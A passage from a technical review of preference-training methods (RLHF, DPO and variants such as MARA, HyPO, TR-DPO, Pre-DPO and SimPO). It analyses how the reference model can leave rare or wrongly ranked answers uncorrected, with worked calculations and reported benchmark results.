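In the second task, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered open-ended questions and a reward model scored its answers. The comparison included GRPO and RLOO, a similar method that evaluates each response relative to the others for the same prompt. GX-Chen and colleagues sampled ten answers per test question, estimated how many distinct ideas they contained, and scored the answers with a second reward model not used in training.

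| Method | Score from the second reward model | Distinct ideas in ten answers |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.17 ± 0.08 | 4.01 ± 0.25 |
| GRPO | 1.32 ± 0.10 | 3.96 ± 0.25 |
| RLOO | 1.28 ± 0.10 | 3.88 ± 0.24 |
| MARA with reverse KL | 1.45 ± 0.10 | 4.14 ± 0.23 |
| MARA with forward KL | 1.60 ± 0.11 | 4.62 ± 0.26 |

The gain in distinct ideas with reverse KL is about one standard error, so it could be chance. The gain with forward KL is more convincing. A third measure, based on how far apart the answers were in meaning, showed no improvement over GRPO or RLOO for either version.

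The last task was drug discovery, where a model writes molecules as strings and a simulation scores them. With a budget of 10,000 evaluations, MARA found 6,834 molecules above the lower of two quality thresholds, compared with 6,569 for the standard method, REINVENT. On a harder version of the task, the counts were 5,635 and 5,433. With a different value of one REINVENT parameter, however, REINVENT found more molecules than MARA on the harder version, 5,544 to 5,353.

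These experiments are reasonable evidence that MARA can keep a model producing several known good answers, but only weak evidence about deep traps, because none of them tested whether MARA could recover an answer that the starting model gave only once in a million attempts.

Sinha and colleagues propose another way to change the rewards, which is to divide each one by the outcome's current probability. They argue that a KL penalty is then no longer needed to prevent collapse and only moves the policy partway back toward the reference. If two outcomes each have a reward of 1, the reference odds are a million to one and β = 0.1, the rare outcome would settle at about 35%, provided each update treats the current probability as a fixed number. However, at the start of training, a single draw of the rare outcome would bring a reward of a million, which could destabilise training.

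### Flattening the reference

*Beyond RLHF* (2025) changes the reference's influence instead of the rewards. It treats preference data as evidence about an ideal language model and derives an objective with an extra bonus for entropy, which measures how widely a policy spreads its probability. If γ is the size of the bonus, the optimal policy is proportional to

π_ref^α·exp(R/(β + γ)), where α = β/(β + γ).

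Raising the reference model's probabilities to a power α between 0 and 1 flattens the distribution. When β and γ are both 0.1, α is one half, and reference odds of one to a million become one to a thousand. Unlike lowering β, flattening the reference helps when rewards are equal.

When rewards differ, flattening can bring the probability of y* closer to that of the common outcome but can't put it ahead. Substituting the new optimum into the odds formula multiplies the final log-odds by α. For the one-in-a-million outcome with ΔR = 1 and β = 0.1, an entropy bonus the same size as β halves the final log-odds from −3.8 to −1.9 and raises the probability of y* from 2.2% to 13%. But multiplying a negative number by α can't make it positive, so the threshold for β stays at 0.072, and above it y* remains less likely than the common outcome.

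Flattening also raises the probability of every other rare outcome, good or bad. Suppose the reference gives a million nonsensical strings a probability of one in a trillion each. Their combined probability is one in a million, the same as y*'s. With α at one half, each string's weight before rescaling becomes one in a million, so their combined weight matches that of the common outcome. The optimal policy then produces nonsense about 47% of the time and y* only 7%. MARA avoids this as long as the reward model scores the nonsense below the threshold.

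*Beyond RLHF* compared its entropy objective with ordinary RLHF on summarising online posts, using GPT-4 to judge the summaries against human-written ones. The entropy objective raised the win rate from 72% to 73% for a 2.8-billion-parameter model and from 82% to 84% for a 6.9-billion-parameter one, with standard deviations of about one point over three runs. These gains are small, and because a win rate measures typical quality, it might not change even if training had brought back a lost kind of answer.

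## When the DPO gradient fades before the ranking is corrected

DPO's loss on a pair, −log σ(β(Δ_θ − Δ_ref)), depends on the reference model only through the margin Δ_ref. Any learning trap in DPO must therefore come from how Δ_ref changes the size of the updates.

### The weight on a pair

Let z stand for β(Δ_θ − Δ_ref), which is the policy's improvement over the reference multiplied by β. The loss is then log(1 + e^(−z)), and its slope with respect to z is −1/(1 + e^z), or −σ(−z). Each unit of Δ_θ changes z by β, so the slope with respect to the policy margin is

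−β·σ(−β(Δ_θ − Δ_ref)).

Gradient descent raises the policy margin Δ_θ. The pair's weight in the gradient is σ(−β(Δ_θ − Δ_ref)), which is 1/2 when the policy and reference margins are equal, approaches 1 as the policy margin falls further below the reference margin, and approaches 0 as it rises further above it.

The full update multiplies this slope by the gradient of Δ_θ, which gives the direction that raises the margin. That gradient doesn't shrink when the preferred response is rare. DPO takes the response from a dataset, whereas PPO can learn from it only after the policy generates it. With only two outcomes, DPO's initial gradient on the log-odds has magnitude β/2 whether the preferred answer has a probability of one half or one in a million. In DPO, the sampling trap therefore affects only answers that appear in no preference pair.

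### Does a bad reference starve the gradient?

Cha and Cho argue that DPO makes negligible updates on pairs involving missing or rare modes, even before their ranking is corrected. They consider a pair in which the reference gives the preferred response a tiny probability and the rejected one a moderate probability. Δ_ref is then very negative, so z is large even when Δ_θ is close to zero, and the gradient weight almost vanishes.

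The arithmetic is correct, but a policy with Δ_θ close to zero has already closed nearly the whole gap. In the pipeline that Cha and Cho criticise, the distilled model is both the reference and the starting point, so at the first update Δ_θ equals Δ_ref and z is zero. The weight is then exactly 1/2 for every pair, however badly the reference ranks it. Their PPO argument has the same flaw.

The claim can hold from the first update if the policy and the reference are different models. If the reference margin is −20 and the policy starts at −5, the starting weight is 0.18 at β = 0.1 and about 0.0000003 at β = 1. In their main experiments, Yuan and colleagues start the policy from a fine-tuned model but use a model that has already had preference training as the reference. A better reference usually raises the starting weight, though. If the reference margin is −5 and the policy starts at −20,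 the starting weight at β = 0.1 is 0.82.

### Premature satisfaction

When the policy starts as a copy of the reference, the gradient weight fades only as the policy improves. On a pessimistic pair, which the reference ranks wrongly, the weight falls below 1/2 as soon as Δ_θ exceeds Δ_ref, even if Δ_θ is still negative. Yuan and colleagues describe this as premature satisfaction.

Take a pair with a reference margin of −20. The ranking becomes correct when Δ_θ passes zero.

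| Policy margin Δ_θ | Weight at β = 0.1 | Weight at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −20 (start) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −15 | 0.38 | 0.007 |
| −10 | 0.27 | 0.00005 |
| −5 | 0.18 | 0.0000003 |
| 0 (ranking flips) | 0.12 | 0.000000002 |

At β = 0.1, the pair still has about a quarter of its initial gradient weight when the ranking flips, but at β = 1 it loses nearly all of that weight within the first quarter of the distance to the flip.

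A margin of −20 means that the reference makes the rejected response 485 million times as probable as the preferred one. An average log-probability difference of only 0.1 per token produces a margin of this size over 200 tokens. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that reference margins for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters, had a standard deviation of about 47. Some of that spread comes from length. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) notes that preferred responses are usually longer, which lowers their total probability. A very negative margin therefore does not prove that the reference rarely produces that kind of answer.

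The weight also determines the relative influence of pairs within a batch. Suppose the reference ranks another pair correctly, with a margin of +20, and the policy's margin on it hasn't changed. That pair has a weight of 0.50. At β = 0.1, the pessimistic pair has a weight of 0.13 after its margin has risen from −20 to −1. DPO therefore gives the correctly ranked pair nearly four times the weight of the pair the policy still ranks incorrectly.

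The fading can also be useful. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that a pessimistic reference is sometimes right and the label wrong, and that their clipped loss could then amplify the error by restoring the full weight.

### Graded preferences

Whether a faded gradient eventually corrects the ranking depends on the labels. Suppose many annotators compare the two responses and a proportion α of them choose the preferred one. The expected loss then includes both kinds of vote:

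−α·log σ(z) − (1 − α)·log σ(−z).

Its slope with respect to z is σ(z) − α, so the net push on the margin is proportional to α − σ(z). Votes for the other response push the margin down, and the two sides balance when σ(z) equals α. Under the Bradley-Terry model, α is σ(Δr), where Δr is the reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. The optimum is therefore

Δ_θ = Δ_ref + Δr/β.

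For the pair at −20 with β = 0.1, the net push depends on how many annotators agree:

| Policy margin Δ_θ | 73% agree | 95% agree | 100% agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| −10 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| 0 | −0.15 | 0.07 | 0.12 |

With 73% agreement, Δr is 1 and training settles at −10, where the rejected response is still 22,000 times as probable as the preferred one. More training would not help. The ranking flips only if Δr exceeds 2, so more than about 88% of annotators must agree. At β = 0.01 the required agreement is only 55%, but at β = 1 no more than about one annotator in 485 million could disagree.

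Chen and colleagues express the same optimum in terms of odds in their Theorem 3.1, where training multiplies the reference odds by (α/(1 − α))^(1/β). That factor equals exp(Δr/β), as in the odds formula for PPO with a KL penalty. With graded preferences and a fully flexible policy, DPO has the same learning trap as PPO and the same threshold for β, so switching between the two methods wouldn't remove the trap.

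The theorem also gives the share of pairs that a perfectly trained model would rank correctly. Chen and colleagues calculated this share for four preference-trained models over a range of β values. It was between 93% and 99% at the median β, and between 67% and 91% at the least favourable β. These figures may be too high, because the calculation used a proportion just below 1 where all raters agreed, which implies a very large Δr. Even so, the optimum appears to leave relatively few pairs in the wrong order at moderate β. The models' actual accuracy was far lower, so most of their errors must have another cause.

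### One label per pair

Most preference datasets record only a single rater's choice or the majority's. If each pair has one label, α is 1 in the data and nothing pushes the margin back down. The loss keeps falling toward zero as Δ_θ grows, so no finite value of Δ_θ minimises it.

According to *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), Azar and colleagues warned in 2023 that DPO may learn under-regularised policies that always choose the same action, because the policy that minimises the loss on the dataset need not stay near the reference. *Improving Attributed Text Generation of Large Language Models via Preference Learning* (2024) describes this problem as DPO overfitting the preferences at the expense of the KL term.

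This is compatible with Cha and Cho's complaint that the reference holds the policy back too much, because the two complaints apply to different stages of training. With unlimited training, the policy can move as far from the reference as the data push it, and every consistent pair ends up in the right order. If the developer stops early, the fading weight may leave a pessimistic pair in the wrong order.

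If the margin rises at a rate proportional to the slope of the loss and no other pair affects it, the time needed to flip the ranking is proportional to e^k + k − 1, where k is β times the size of the negative reference margin. If the weight stayed at 1/2, the time would instead be proportional to 2k. For the pair at −20, fading makes the flip take about twice as long at β = 0.1, which is a nuisance, and about 12 million times as long at β = 1, which makes the trap effectively permanent.

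Real training runs are short. Yuan and colleagues train for one pass over about 61,000 pairs in batches of 128. That is fewer than 500 updates, and each pair contributes directly to only one of them. A pair in the first batch gets its full starting weight of 1/2. If its ranking is still wrong at the end, the likelier reason is that the margin had far to move, rather than that the gradient faded. Chen and colleagues trained for longer and still found that few wrongly ranked pairs had been corrected by the point of lowest validation loss, where a developer would normally stop. At β = 0.1, a reference margin of −20 hinders correction more by increasing the distance the margin must move than by letting the gradient fade.

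Chen and colleagues stress that people may disagree even when each pair has only one label. A network also shares parameters across prompts, so conflicting labels on similar pairs can act like graded preferences. Suppose a dataset has 100 near-identical prompts about stained jumpers, and the labels favour vinegar on 80 and the hot wash on 20. For a model that can't tell these prompts apart, α is effectively 0.8. With a reference margin of −20 and β = 0.1, the model's margin would settle at about −6. Ordinary training probably falls somewhere between the two cases.

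Azar and colleagues' remedy for overfitting was identity preference optimisation (IPO), which replaces the DPO loss with

(Δ_θ − Δ_ref − 1/(2β))².

IPO's loss has a finite minimum even with one label per pair. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, describes a synthetic experiment in which DPO was prone to overfitting and IPO could avoid it. But IPO sets the same target improvement for every pair, whatever the reference margin, so it can leave a badly ranked pair uncorrected where DPO would only be slow to correct it. At β = 0.1 the target is 5, so the pair at −20 would stop at −15. It would flip only if β were below 0.025.

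### How low the loss has to go

Developers usually monitor the loss, which can fall a long way without any change in the rankings. Chen and colleagues' Theorem 4.1 gives the exact relation. A policy ranks a pair correctly if and only if its loss on that pair is at most

−log σ(−β·Δ_ref).

The result holds because the ranking is correct when Δ_θ ≥ 0, that is, when z ≥ −β·Δ_ref, and the loss always falls as z rises.

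With β = 0.1, the loss on the pair with a reference margin of −20 must fall from 0.69 to 0.13 before the policy ranks it correctly. For a pair at +20, the ranking stays correct unless the loss rises above 2.13. A loss of 0.30 on both pairs would mean that the policy margin had improved by about 10.5 on each, to −9.5 on the first and +30.5 on the second, so only the second would be ranked correctly. If the reference already ranks a pair correctly, any loss below 0.69 guarantees that the policy does too.

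Chen and colleagues' theorem doesn't support their general conclusion that even mild ranking errors in the reference can make correction virtually impossible. Correcting a reference margin of −1 at β = 0.1 requires a loss of 0.64, barely below the starting value. Their conclusion is reasonable for a margin of −20 at β = 1, which requires a loss of about 0.000000002. The theorem also doesn't establish how many updates it takes to reach a given loss.

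### Is DPO equivalent to RLHF only under a condition?

Yang and colleagues argue that the usual derivation of DPO hides an assumption. They say that DPO and RLHF optimise equivalent objectives if and only if, for every pair,

Δ_ref > −Δr/β.

This is the condition under which the optimal RLHF policy ranks the pair correctly. For the pair at −20 with β = 0.1, it again requires Δr to exceed 2. When the condition fails, they argue, RLHF settles at a negative margin, while DPO pushes the policy to increase its advantage over the reference without limit. They define an "undesirable solution space" of policies whose margin lies between Δ_ref and zero, where the DPO loss has fallen but the ranking is still wrong. Premature satisfaction occurs in this same region.

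Their proof of the equivalence uses graded preferences to show that DPO and RLHF agree when the condition holds, but a single label to show that they differ when it fails. The single-label argument constructs a policy with a slightly larger margin and a lower DPO loss, which is also possible when the condition holds. For example, with Δ_ref = 0, Δr = 1 and β = 0.1, RLHF settles at a margin of 10, while single-label DPO can always lower its loss by increasing the margin. With graded preferences and a fully flexible policy, the two methods share an optimum whether or not the condition holds. Yang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the algebra behind DPO works for either sign of the optimal margin.

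*Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO recovers the RLHF policy under a different condition, namely that the model can represent the true rewards through its own probabilities. A real network has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so it usually can't. DPO then finds the closest rewards the model can represent, giving more weight to pairs that are compared more often.

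Their example has three responses, A, B and C, with rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The reference model gives all three the same probability. The policy has a single parameter, which can make A more likely only by making B less likely. If nearly all the comparisons are between A and C, DPO makes A more likely because people prefer it to C. This makes B, the best response, less likely and reduces the average reward. RLHF would move the parameter the other way, even though every reference margin is zero and Yang and colleagues' condition therefore holds for all pairs.

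Their condition is therefore better understood as a test of whether the optimum shared by graded DPO and RLHF ranks a pair correctly. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1, they found 45.5% of pairs failed it. The average value of Δr/β was 0.20, which implies a typical reward gap of 0.02. Under Bradley-Terry, annotators would then choose the better response 50.5% of the time, so the reward scores were probably on too small a scale for this test. The failure rate may still be high on a more realistic scale. If the reference margins were normally distributed, a reward gap of 1 on every pair would reduce it only to about 37%.

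### Where the analyses agree

Yuan and colleagues study the weight, Chen and colleagues the loss, and Yang and colleagues the optimum. All three results depend on the same quantity, β times the size of the negative reference margin. At β = 0.1 they give these values:

| Reference margin | Weight when the ranking flips | Loss when the ranking flips | Agreement needed with graded labels | Delay from fading with single labels |
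|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 52.5% | 1.03 times |
| −20 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 88% | 2.1 times |
| −47 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 99.1% | 12 times |
| −100 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | 99.995% | 1,100 times |

The gradient weight at the flip equals 1 minus the agreement that graded DPO needs to correct the ranking. If 88% of annotators have to agree, the weight is 12%. Single-label DPO therefore has a weak gradient near the flip on the pairs that graded DPO would leave in the wrong order. At this β, the gradient weakens only slightly for a reference margin of a few units, but the weight shrinks roughly exponentially once the margin is beyond about −20.

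Correcting a ranking doesn't necessarily make the better answer common. The margin is a difference between two log-probabilities, so DPO can raise it by making the rejected response less likely. With the original stain-removal reference, DPO could rank vinegar above the hot wash by cutting the hot wash from 0.70 to below 0.01 and moving the probability it loses to cold water, while vinegar stays at 0.01. Chen and colleagues note that other researchers have seen DPO reduce the probability of both responses in a pair.

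## What DPO-trained models do with pairs the reference model ranks wrongly

DPO can leave a pair in the wrong order because its gradient shrinks, because disagreement among annotators makes that order optimal for the loss, or because training stops too soon. Researchers have measured how often rankings stay wrong, and some have tested whether changing the reference model's role helps.

### How rarely rankings change

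In 2024, Chen and colleagues measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which a model gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. They tested open models on samples of 1,000 examples from common preference datasets. Most preference-trained models scored below 60%. On the AlpacaFarm validation set, for example, Llama 2 7B Chat, Gemma 7B IT, Tulu 2 7B DPO and Zephyr 7B DPO ranked 40% to 42% of pairs correctly, worse than guessing. The same models reached 53% or 54% when the comparison used average log-probability per token instead of the total, to correct for the greater length of preferred responses.

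DPO hardly changed these rankings. Zephyr's accuracy on AlpacaFarm, without the length correction, was 41.5% before DPO and 42.1% after. Tulu 2 went from 41.9% to 42.1%. Zephyr's developers used a different dataset, UltraFeedback, for DPO, so the Zephyr comparison partly measures how well rankings transfer to new data.

Chen and colleagues also used DPO to train GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human choices between chatbot replies, with three random seeds for each model. In the Pythia run they describe in most detail, they followed 1,000 training pairs. When validation loss was lowest, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs it initially ranked wrongly. The loss had fallen mostly because margins grew on pairs the model already ranked correctly.

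The hardest pairs that Chen and colleagues list suggest that fading isn't always the obstacle. Three of them have reference margins of −458, −423 and −419, and in each the preferred response is much longer than the rejected one. One pair prefers a long paragraph about choosing a VPN service to "You're welcome." After training, the average losses on the three pairs were 3.05, 2.2 and 0.95, all above the starting value of 0.69, so in at least some runs the policy margin had fallen below the reference margin. A loss of 3.05 corresponds to a gradient weight of 0.95, close to the maximum, so updates from other pairs must have outweighed this pair's strong push towards a higher policy margin.

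In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) found that DPO generally lowers token probabilities, which could have this effect. If every token loses 0.05 in log-probability, a 150-token response loses 7.5 and a 4-token response loses 0.2.

### Lower β, more correct rankings

Liu and colleagues tested the reference's influence more directly by varying β. They ran DPO on two fine-tuned models with about 7 billion parameters each, Mistral and Tulu 2. The reference for each was a copy of the model from before DPO training. They trained on the 64,000 pairs in UltraFeedback, whose responses GPT-4 had scored.

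The table below gives the share of held-out pairs that each model ranked correctly and its score on AlpacaEval 2. In this benchmark, GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 804 instructions with answers that GPT-4 wrote. The score is the percentage of comparisons the model wins, corrected for GPT-4's bias toward long answers.

| β | Mistral: correct rankings | Mistral: score | Tulu 2: correct rankings | Tulu 2: score |
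|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 43.5% | 7.57 | 43.9% | 8.50 |
| 0.1 | 49.5% | 14.03 | 46.2% | 9.38 |
| 0.05 | 51.3% | 13.29 | 48.3% | 9.96 |
| 0.02 | 54.4% | 16.06 | 53.6% | 10.46 |
| 0.01 | 60.5% | 16.25 | 60.5% | 7.86 |
| 0.005 | 70.4% | 12.36 | 68.0% | Degenerate output |

Because the reference and the data stayed the same, this is good evidence that keeping the model close to the reference leaves many pairs in the wrong order. The result fits the earlier analysis, in which the gradient weight and the optimum both depend on β times the reference margin, but it can't show whether the weight or the optimum matters more.

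Better rankings didn't always bring better answers. Mistral scored highest when it still ranked about 40% of pairs wrongly, and Tulu 2 when it still ranked about 46% wrongly. Chen and colleagues saw a similar conflict when they multiplied the reference margin in the DPO loss by factors between 0 and 2. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together while the model stayed near its starting point, but as it moved further away, accuracy kept rising and the win rate fell. They suspect that increasing the margins too much damages the general writing ability a model learns in pretraining.

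### Clipping the reference margin

Yuan and colleagues looked for a way to correct rankings without weakening the reference on every pair, and first checked whether a better reference would be enough. They calculated reference margins on the UltraFeedback training pairs under three versions of Llama-3-8B: the pretrained model, a fine-tuned version, and a fine-tuned version further trained with simple preference optimisation (SimPO), which uses no reference model. The better versions had fewer pessimistic pairs, but about 45% of pairs remained pessimistic even under the SimPO version.

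Length probably accounts for part of that 45%. SimPO compares average log-probabilities per token, while Yuan and colleagues used totals. If the preferred response has 300 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.9, and the rejected one has 200 tokens averaging −1.0, the model ranks the pair correctly by average but wrongly by total, with a margin of −70.

Their alternative, Hybrid-DPO or HyPO, replaces Δ_ref with max(0, Δ_ref) in the loss:

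−log σ(β(Δ_θ − max(0, Δ_ref))).

A different method from 2024 is also called HyPO. The loss described here is the same as DPO's, except that it treats the reference margin as zero when the reference ranks a pair wrongly. The gradient weights under the two losses, for a pair with a reference margin of −20 and β = 0.1, are as follows.

| Policy margin | DPO weight | HyPO weight |
|---|---|---|
| −20 (start) | 0.50 | 0.88 |
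| −10 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 0 (ranking flips) | 0.12 | 0.50 |

The clip also moves the optimum when annotators disagree. Suppose each annotator's vote enters the data as a separate pair. Votes for the response the reference prefers keep their full reference margin of +20, but the agreement needed to correct the ranking still falls from 88% to 64%. With 73% agreement, DPO would settle at a margin of −10 and HyPO at about +6.

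To test the effect of the clip alone, Yuan and colleagues trained the same fine-tuned Llama-3-8B model on UltraFeedback with DPO and with HyPO, keeping the reference and all other settings the same. The DPO model ranked 55.9% of held-out pairs correctly and the HyPO model 60.4%. The average policy margin on pessimistic pairs also rose faster and further with HyPO. On AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 preferred the HyPO model's answers to the DPO model's 55.9% of the time. With about 800 prompts, the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain that lead, but the figures come from a single run, and another random seed might give a different gap.

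Yuan and colleagues also tried adding a term to DPO that trains the model to imitate the preferred responses. At the best strength they found for this term, ranking accuracy reached only 56.3%. The clip's effect therefore seems to come from the comparison between the two responses, not just from extra training on the preferred one.

The experiment shows that the reference term made some rankings harder to correct, but it doesn't show that premature satisfaction was the reason. Yuan and colleagues used β = 0.01, where DPO's weight on a pair with a reference margin of −20 only falls from 0.50 to 0.45 before the ranking flips. The clip matters more for pairs with much worse margins. At a reference margin of −100, it raises the weight at the flip from 0.27 to 0.50, but it also raises the starting weight from 0.50 to 0.73. Badly ranked pairs therefore get more weight from the first update, before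 any weight has faded. To test fading alone, an experiment could keep each pessimistic pair's weight at 0.50 until its ranking flips.

### What the 41% gain includes

Yuan and colleagues report that HyPO improves on DPO by 41.2% on average across their main benchmarks. This is a relative gain, so a rise from 20 to 28 would count as 40%. Besides the clip, the version that achieved this gain uses a better reference, a model of the same architecture already trained with SimPO. It also requires the policy to achieve a margin of 10 on top of the clipped reference margin.

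Their ablation, which removes these parts in turn, gives the following AlpacaEval 2 scores for the fine-tuned Llama-3-8B model.

| Training method | Length-controlled score | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 24.3 | 21.9 |
| Clip only | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Clip and added margin | 29.3 | 27.1 |
| Clip and better reference | 33.2 | 32.5 |
| Clip, better reference and added margin | 34.7 | 33.6 |

The clip alone raises the length-controlled score by 4.5 points, or about 19%, out of a total gain of 10.4 points. Averaged over both scores and both models, the second being Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it adds 4.7 of 8.9 points. The better reference adds about as much as the clip. No run in the ablation combines ordinary DPO with the better reference, so we can't tell how much of that second gain depends on clipping.

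Some of the clip's benefit may come from longer answers. The raw win rate rose by 6.6 points, while the length-corrected win rate rose by 4.5. This would make sense if many of the pairs that gained weight had preferred responses that were long, as Chen and colleagues' hardest examples do.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that HyPO preserves general abilities, and its average score over six other tasks was the highest in three of their four model settings. But on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, HyPO scored lower than DPO with the fine-tuned Llama-3-8B model (49.7% against 54.7%) and the Instruct model (70.3% against 73.5%).

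Wrong labels are a more basic risk, because the clip amplifies their effect when the reference model ranks the pair correctly. AlpacaEval 2 is poorly suited to detecting this problem because GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback and also judges the benchmark, so learning GPT-4's errors could raise a model's score.

### References from stronger models

If pessimistic pairs hold DPO back, a stronger model that ranks more pairs correctly should make a better reference. Liu and colleagues tried two stronger references, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, with their Mistral and Tulu 2 models. On their own, the two references scored 20.55 and 34.40 on AlpacaEval 2. The table gives each trained model's score with each reference, at the best β for that reference.

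| Reference | Mistral | Tulu 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own starting copy | 16.25 | 10.46 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 20.25 | 7.85 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 15.37 | 11.17 |

Each model improved only with a reference from its own family (Tulu 2 starts from Llama 2). Liu and colleagues conclude that the reference must be compatible with the model being trained, although they couldn't say exactly what makes two models compatible.

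The gains probably come mainly from imitating the reference. The best β for the compatible references was 1.0, compared with 0.01 or 0.02 when the reference was a copy of the model itself. At β = 1.0, the optimum lies close to the reference's margins. The fading on pairs the reference ranks wrongly is also severe at this value, so it should have been a poor choice if those pairs were the main problem. Mistral's final score of 20.25 was almost the same as its reference's 20.55, which also suggests imitation.

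### Updating the reference during training

*Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2024) introduces trust region DPO (TR-DPO), which moves the reference model toward the policy during training. A soft version mixes some of the policy's parameters into the reference after every update, and a hard version copies the whole policy into the reference at fixed intervals.

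Copying the trained model into the reference can help with pessimistic pairs. At β = 0.1, a pair whose margin has moved from −20 to −10 has a gradient weight of 0.27, and a new copy resets the weight to 0.50. The copy also moves the optimum, because with 73% agreement among annotators, DPO settles 10 above the reference margin. If each round of training reached its optimum, the margin would move from −20 to −10, then to 0, and then to +10.

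But copying also restores the weight on pairs that the policy already ranks correctly. Gorbatovski and colleagues designed TR-DPO to reduce a different problem, overoptimisation, in which answers get worse as the policy moves further from the reference. They argue that DPO often shifts probability from both responses in a pair to text unlike the training data, and that this is hard to reverse once the loss has flattened out. In a small artificial problem, DPO made sequences outside the training data more likely, while TR-DPO made them less likely and the preferred sequences more likely.

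On AlpacaEval 2, a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B model scored 18.2 with DPO, 27.3 with soft TR-DPO and 27.7 with hard TR-DPO. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 40.3 with DPO, 43.5 with soft TR-DPO and 42.8 with hard TR-DPO. Gorbatovski and colleagues took the DPO scores from an earlier paper. When Yuan and colleagues compared the methods on a similar fine-tuned model, DPO scored 24.3 and TR-DPO 31.8. The DPO scores for the two fine-tuned models differ by 6.1 points, which is more than the clip's gain of 4.5, so a small difference between methods from separate papers is weak evidence that one is better.

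TR-DPO was less consistent with Pythia models. GPT-4 compared 500 summaries from the soft version of TR-DPO with summaries from DPO. TR-DPO won 46.4% of the comparisons and lost 41.8% with the 2.8-billion-parameter model, but won 40.0% and lost 47.8% with the 6.9-billion-parameter model.

Gorbatovski and colleagues also measured each 2.8-billion-parameter model's KL divergence from its starting point. At large divergences, TR-DPO's answers were better than DPO's at the same divergence. This supports the explanation that TR-DPO improved on DPO by reducing overoptimisation, which it could have done without correcting any pessimistic pairs.

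### A guiding reference

*Improving Data Utilization in Direct Preference Optimization Using a Guiding Reference Model* (2025) proposes Pre-DPO, which trains on the same data twice:

1. Train the fine-tuned model with DPO or SimPO.
2. Keep the result as a guiding reference.
3. Go back to the original fine-tuned model and train it with DPO against the guiding reference.

The guiding reference's margins show which rankings the model was able to learn in the first round, and they set the weights in the second. Suppose the policy starts both rounds with a margin of −20 on each of two pairs, and β is 0.1. If the first round raises one pair's margin to +10, that pair starts the second round with a weight of 0.95. If it lowers the other pair's margin to −25, that pair starts with a weight of 0.38.

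Pre-DPO therefore favours pairs that are easy to learn, while HyPO gives more weight to those that the reference ranks badly. In experiments with Llama-3.2 models with 3 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion, Pre-DPO still raised scores by an average of 2.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 2.6 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of more difficult prompts. This may be because many difficult pairs have ambiguous or wrong labels, in which case giving them less weight would help.

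These results also affect how to read Yuan and colleagues' ablation. Their better reference is a SimPO-trained model guiding a policy that hasn't yet had preference training, as in Pre-DPO with SimPO in the first round. Part of the full version's gain may come from emphasising learnable pairs.

### No reference at all

SimPO removes the reference from the loss. Let A₊ and A₋ be the average log-probabilities per token of the preferred and rejected responses. SimPO minimises

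−log σ(s(A₊ − A₋) − m),

where s sets the scale and m is a target margin. Without a reference, no pair can be pessimistic, and the gradient fades only as the policy's own ranking improves. In Yuan and colleagues' comparison, SimPO scored 30.7 on AlpacaEval 2 with the fine-tuned Llama-3-8B model, against 24.3 for DPO. It also beat DPO in their other three model settings. SimPO's score was above the 28.8 that HyPO reached with the clip alone.

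SimPO, however, also differs from DPO by adding a length correction and a target margin. To isolate the effect of the reference, Liu and colleagues removed Δ_ref from the DPO loss without making these other changes. They tuned the scale for each method and trained the same Mistral model.

| | Correct rankings | AlpacaEval 2 score | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 60.5% | 16.25 | 359 |
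| DPO without the reference | 69.7% | 12.84 | 745 |

Removing the reference model corrected more rankings but lowered the score and doubled answer length. SimPO's advantage over DPO must therefore depend at least partly on its length correction or target margin.

SimPO's rankings also provide no evidence that it scores higher than DPO because it corrects more of the pairs DPO ranks wrongly. By total log-probability, the SimPO model still ranked about 45% of the UltraFeedback training pairs wrongly, while Yuan and colleagues' DPO model ranked 44% of held-out pairs wrongly. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from different sets of pairs.

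### Wrong rankings and missing answers

A pessimistic pair doesn't necessarily contain a rare kind of answer, because length alone can make a pair pessimistic. A rare answer can also appear in a pair that the reference ranks correctly. In the stain-removal example, the reference gives the rare vinegar answer a probability of 0.01. If a pair compares it with an answer with probability 0.001, the reference margin is +2.3, and HyPO would treat the pair exactly as DPO does.

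AlpacaEval 2 scores are also a poor measure of whether rare answers return, because the benchmark judges only one answer per prompt. If training raised the vinegar answer from 1% to 5%, 95% of samples would still not contain it. A small general improvement in wording could raise the score more than the return of many lost answers would.

Gorbatovski and colleagues came closer to testing whether rare answers recover. They measured how much a model's answers resemble one another and found that TR-DPO gave better answers than DPO at the same level of variety, but this doesn't show whether a particular answer recovered. To test that, researchers would need to pick kinds of answers that the reference model rarely gives, include them in the preference pairs, and count how often they appear in thousands of samples after training with DPO and with HyPO.

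## Outcomes that never appear in the training data

A DPO dataset can include an answer that the reference model almost never gives. PPO and GRPO learn from the policy's own responses, so they can reward such an answer only after the policy has produced it. If the answer is very rare, the policy may never produce it, with or without a KL penalty.

### The chance of drawing a rare answer

If an outcome has probability p on each draw, the chance of drawing it at least once in N independent draws is

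1 − (1 − p)^N.

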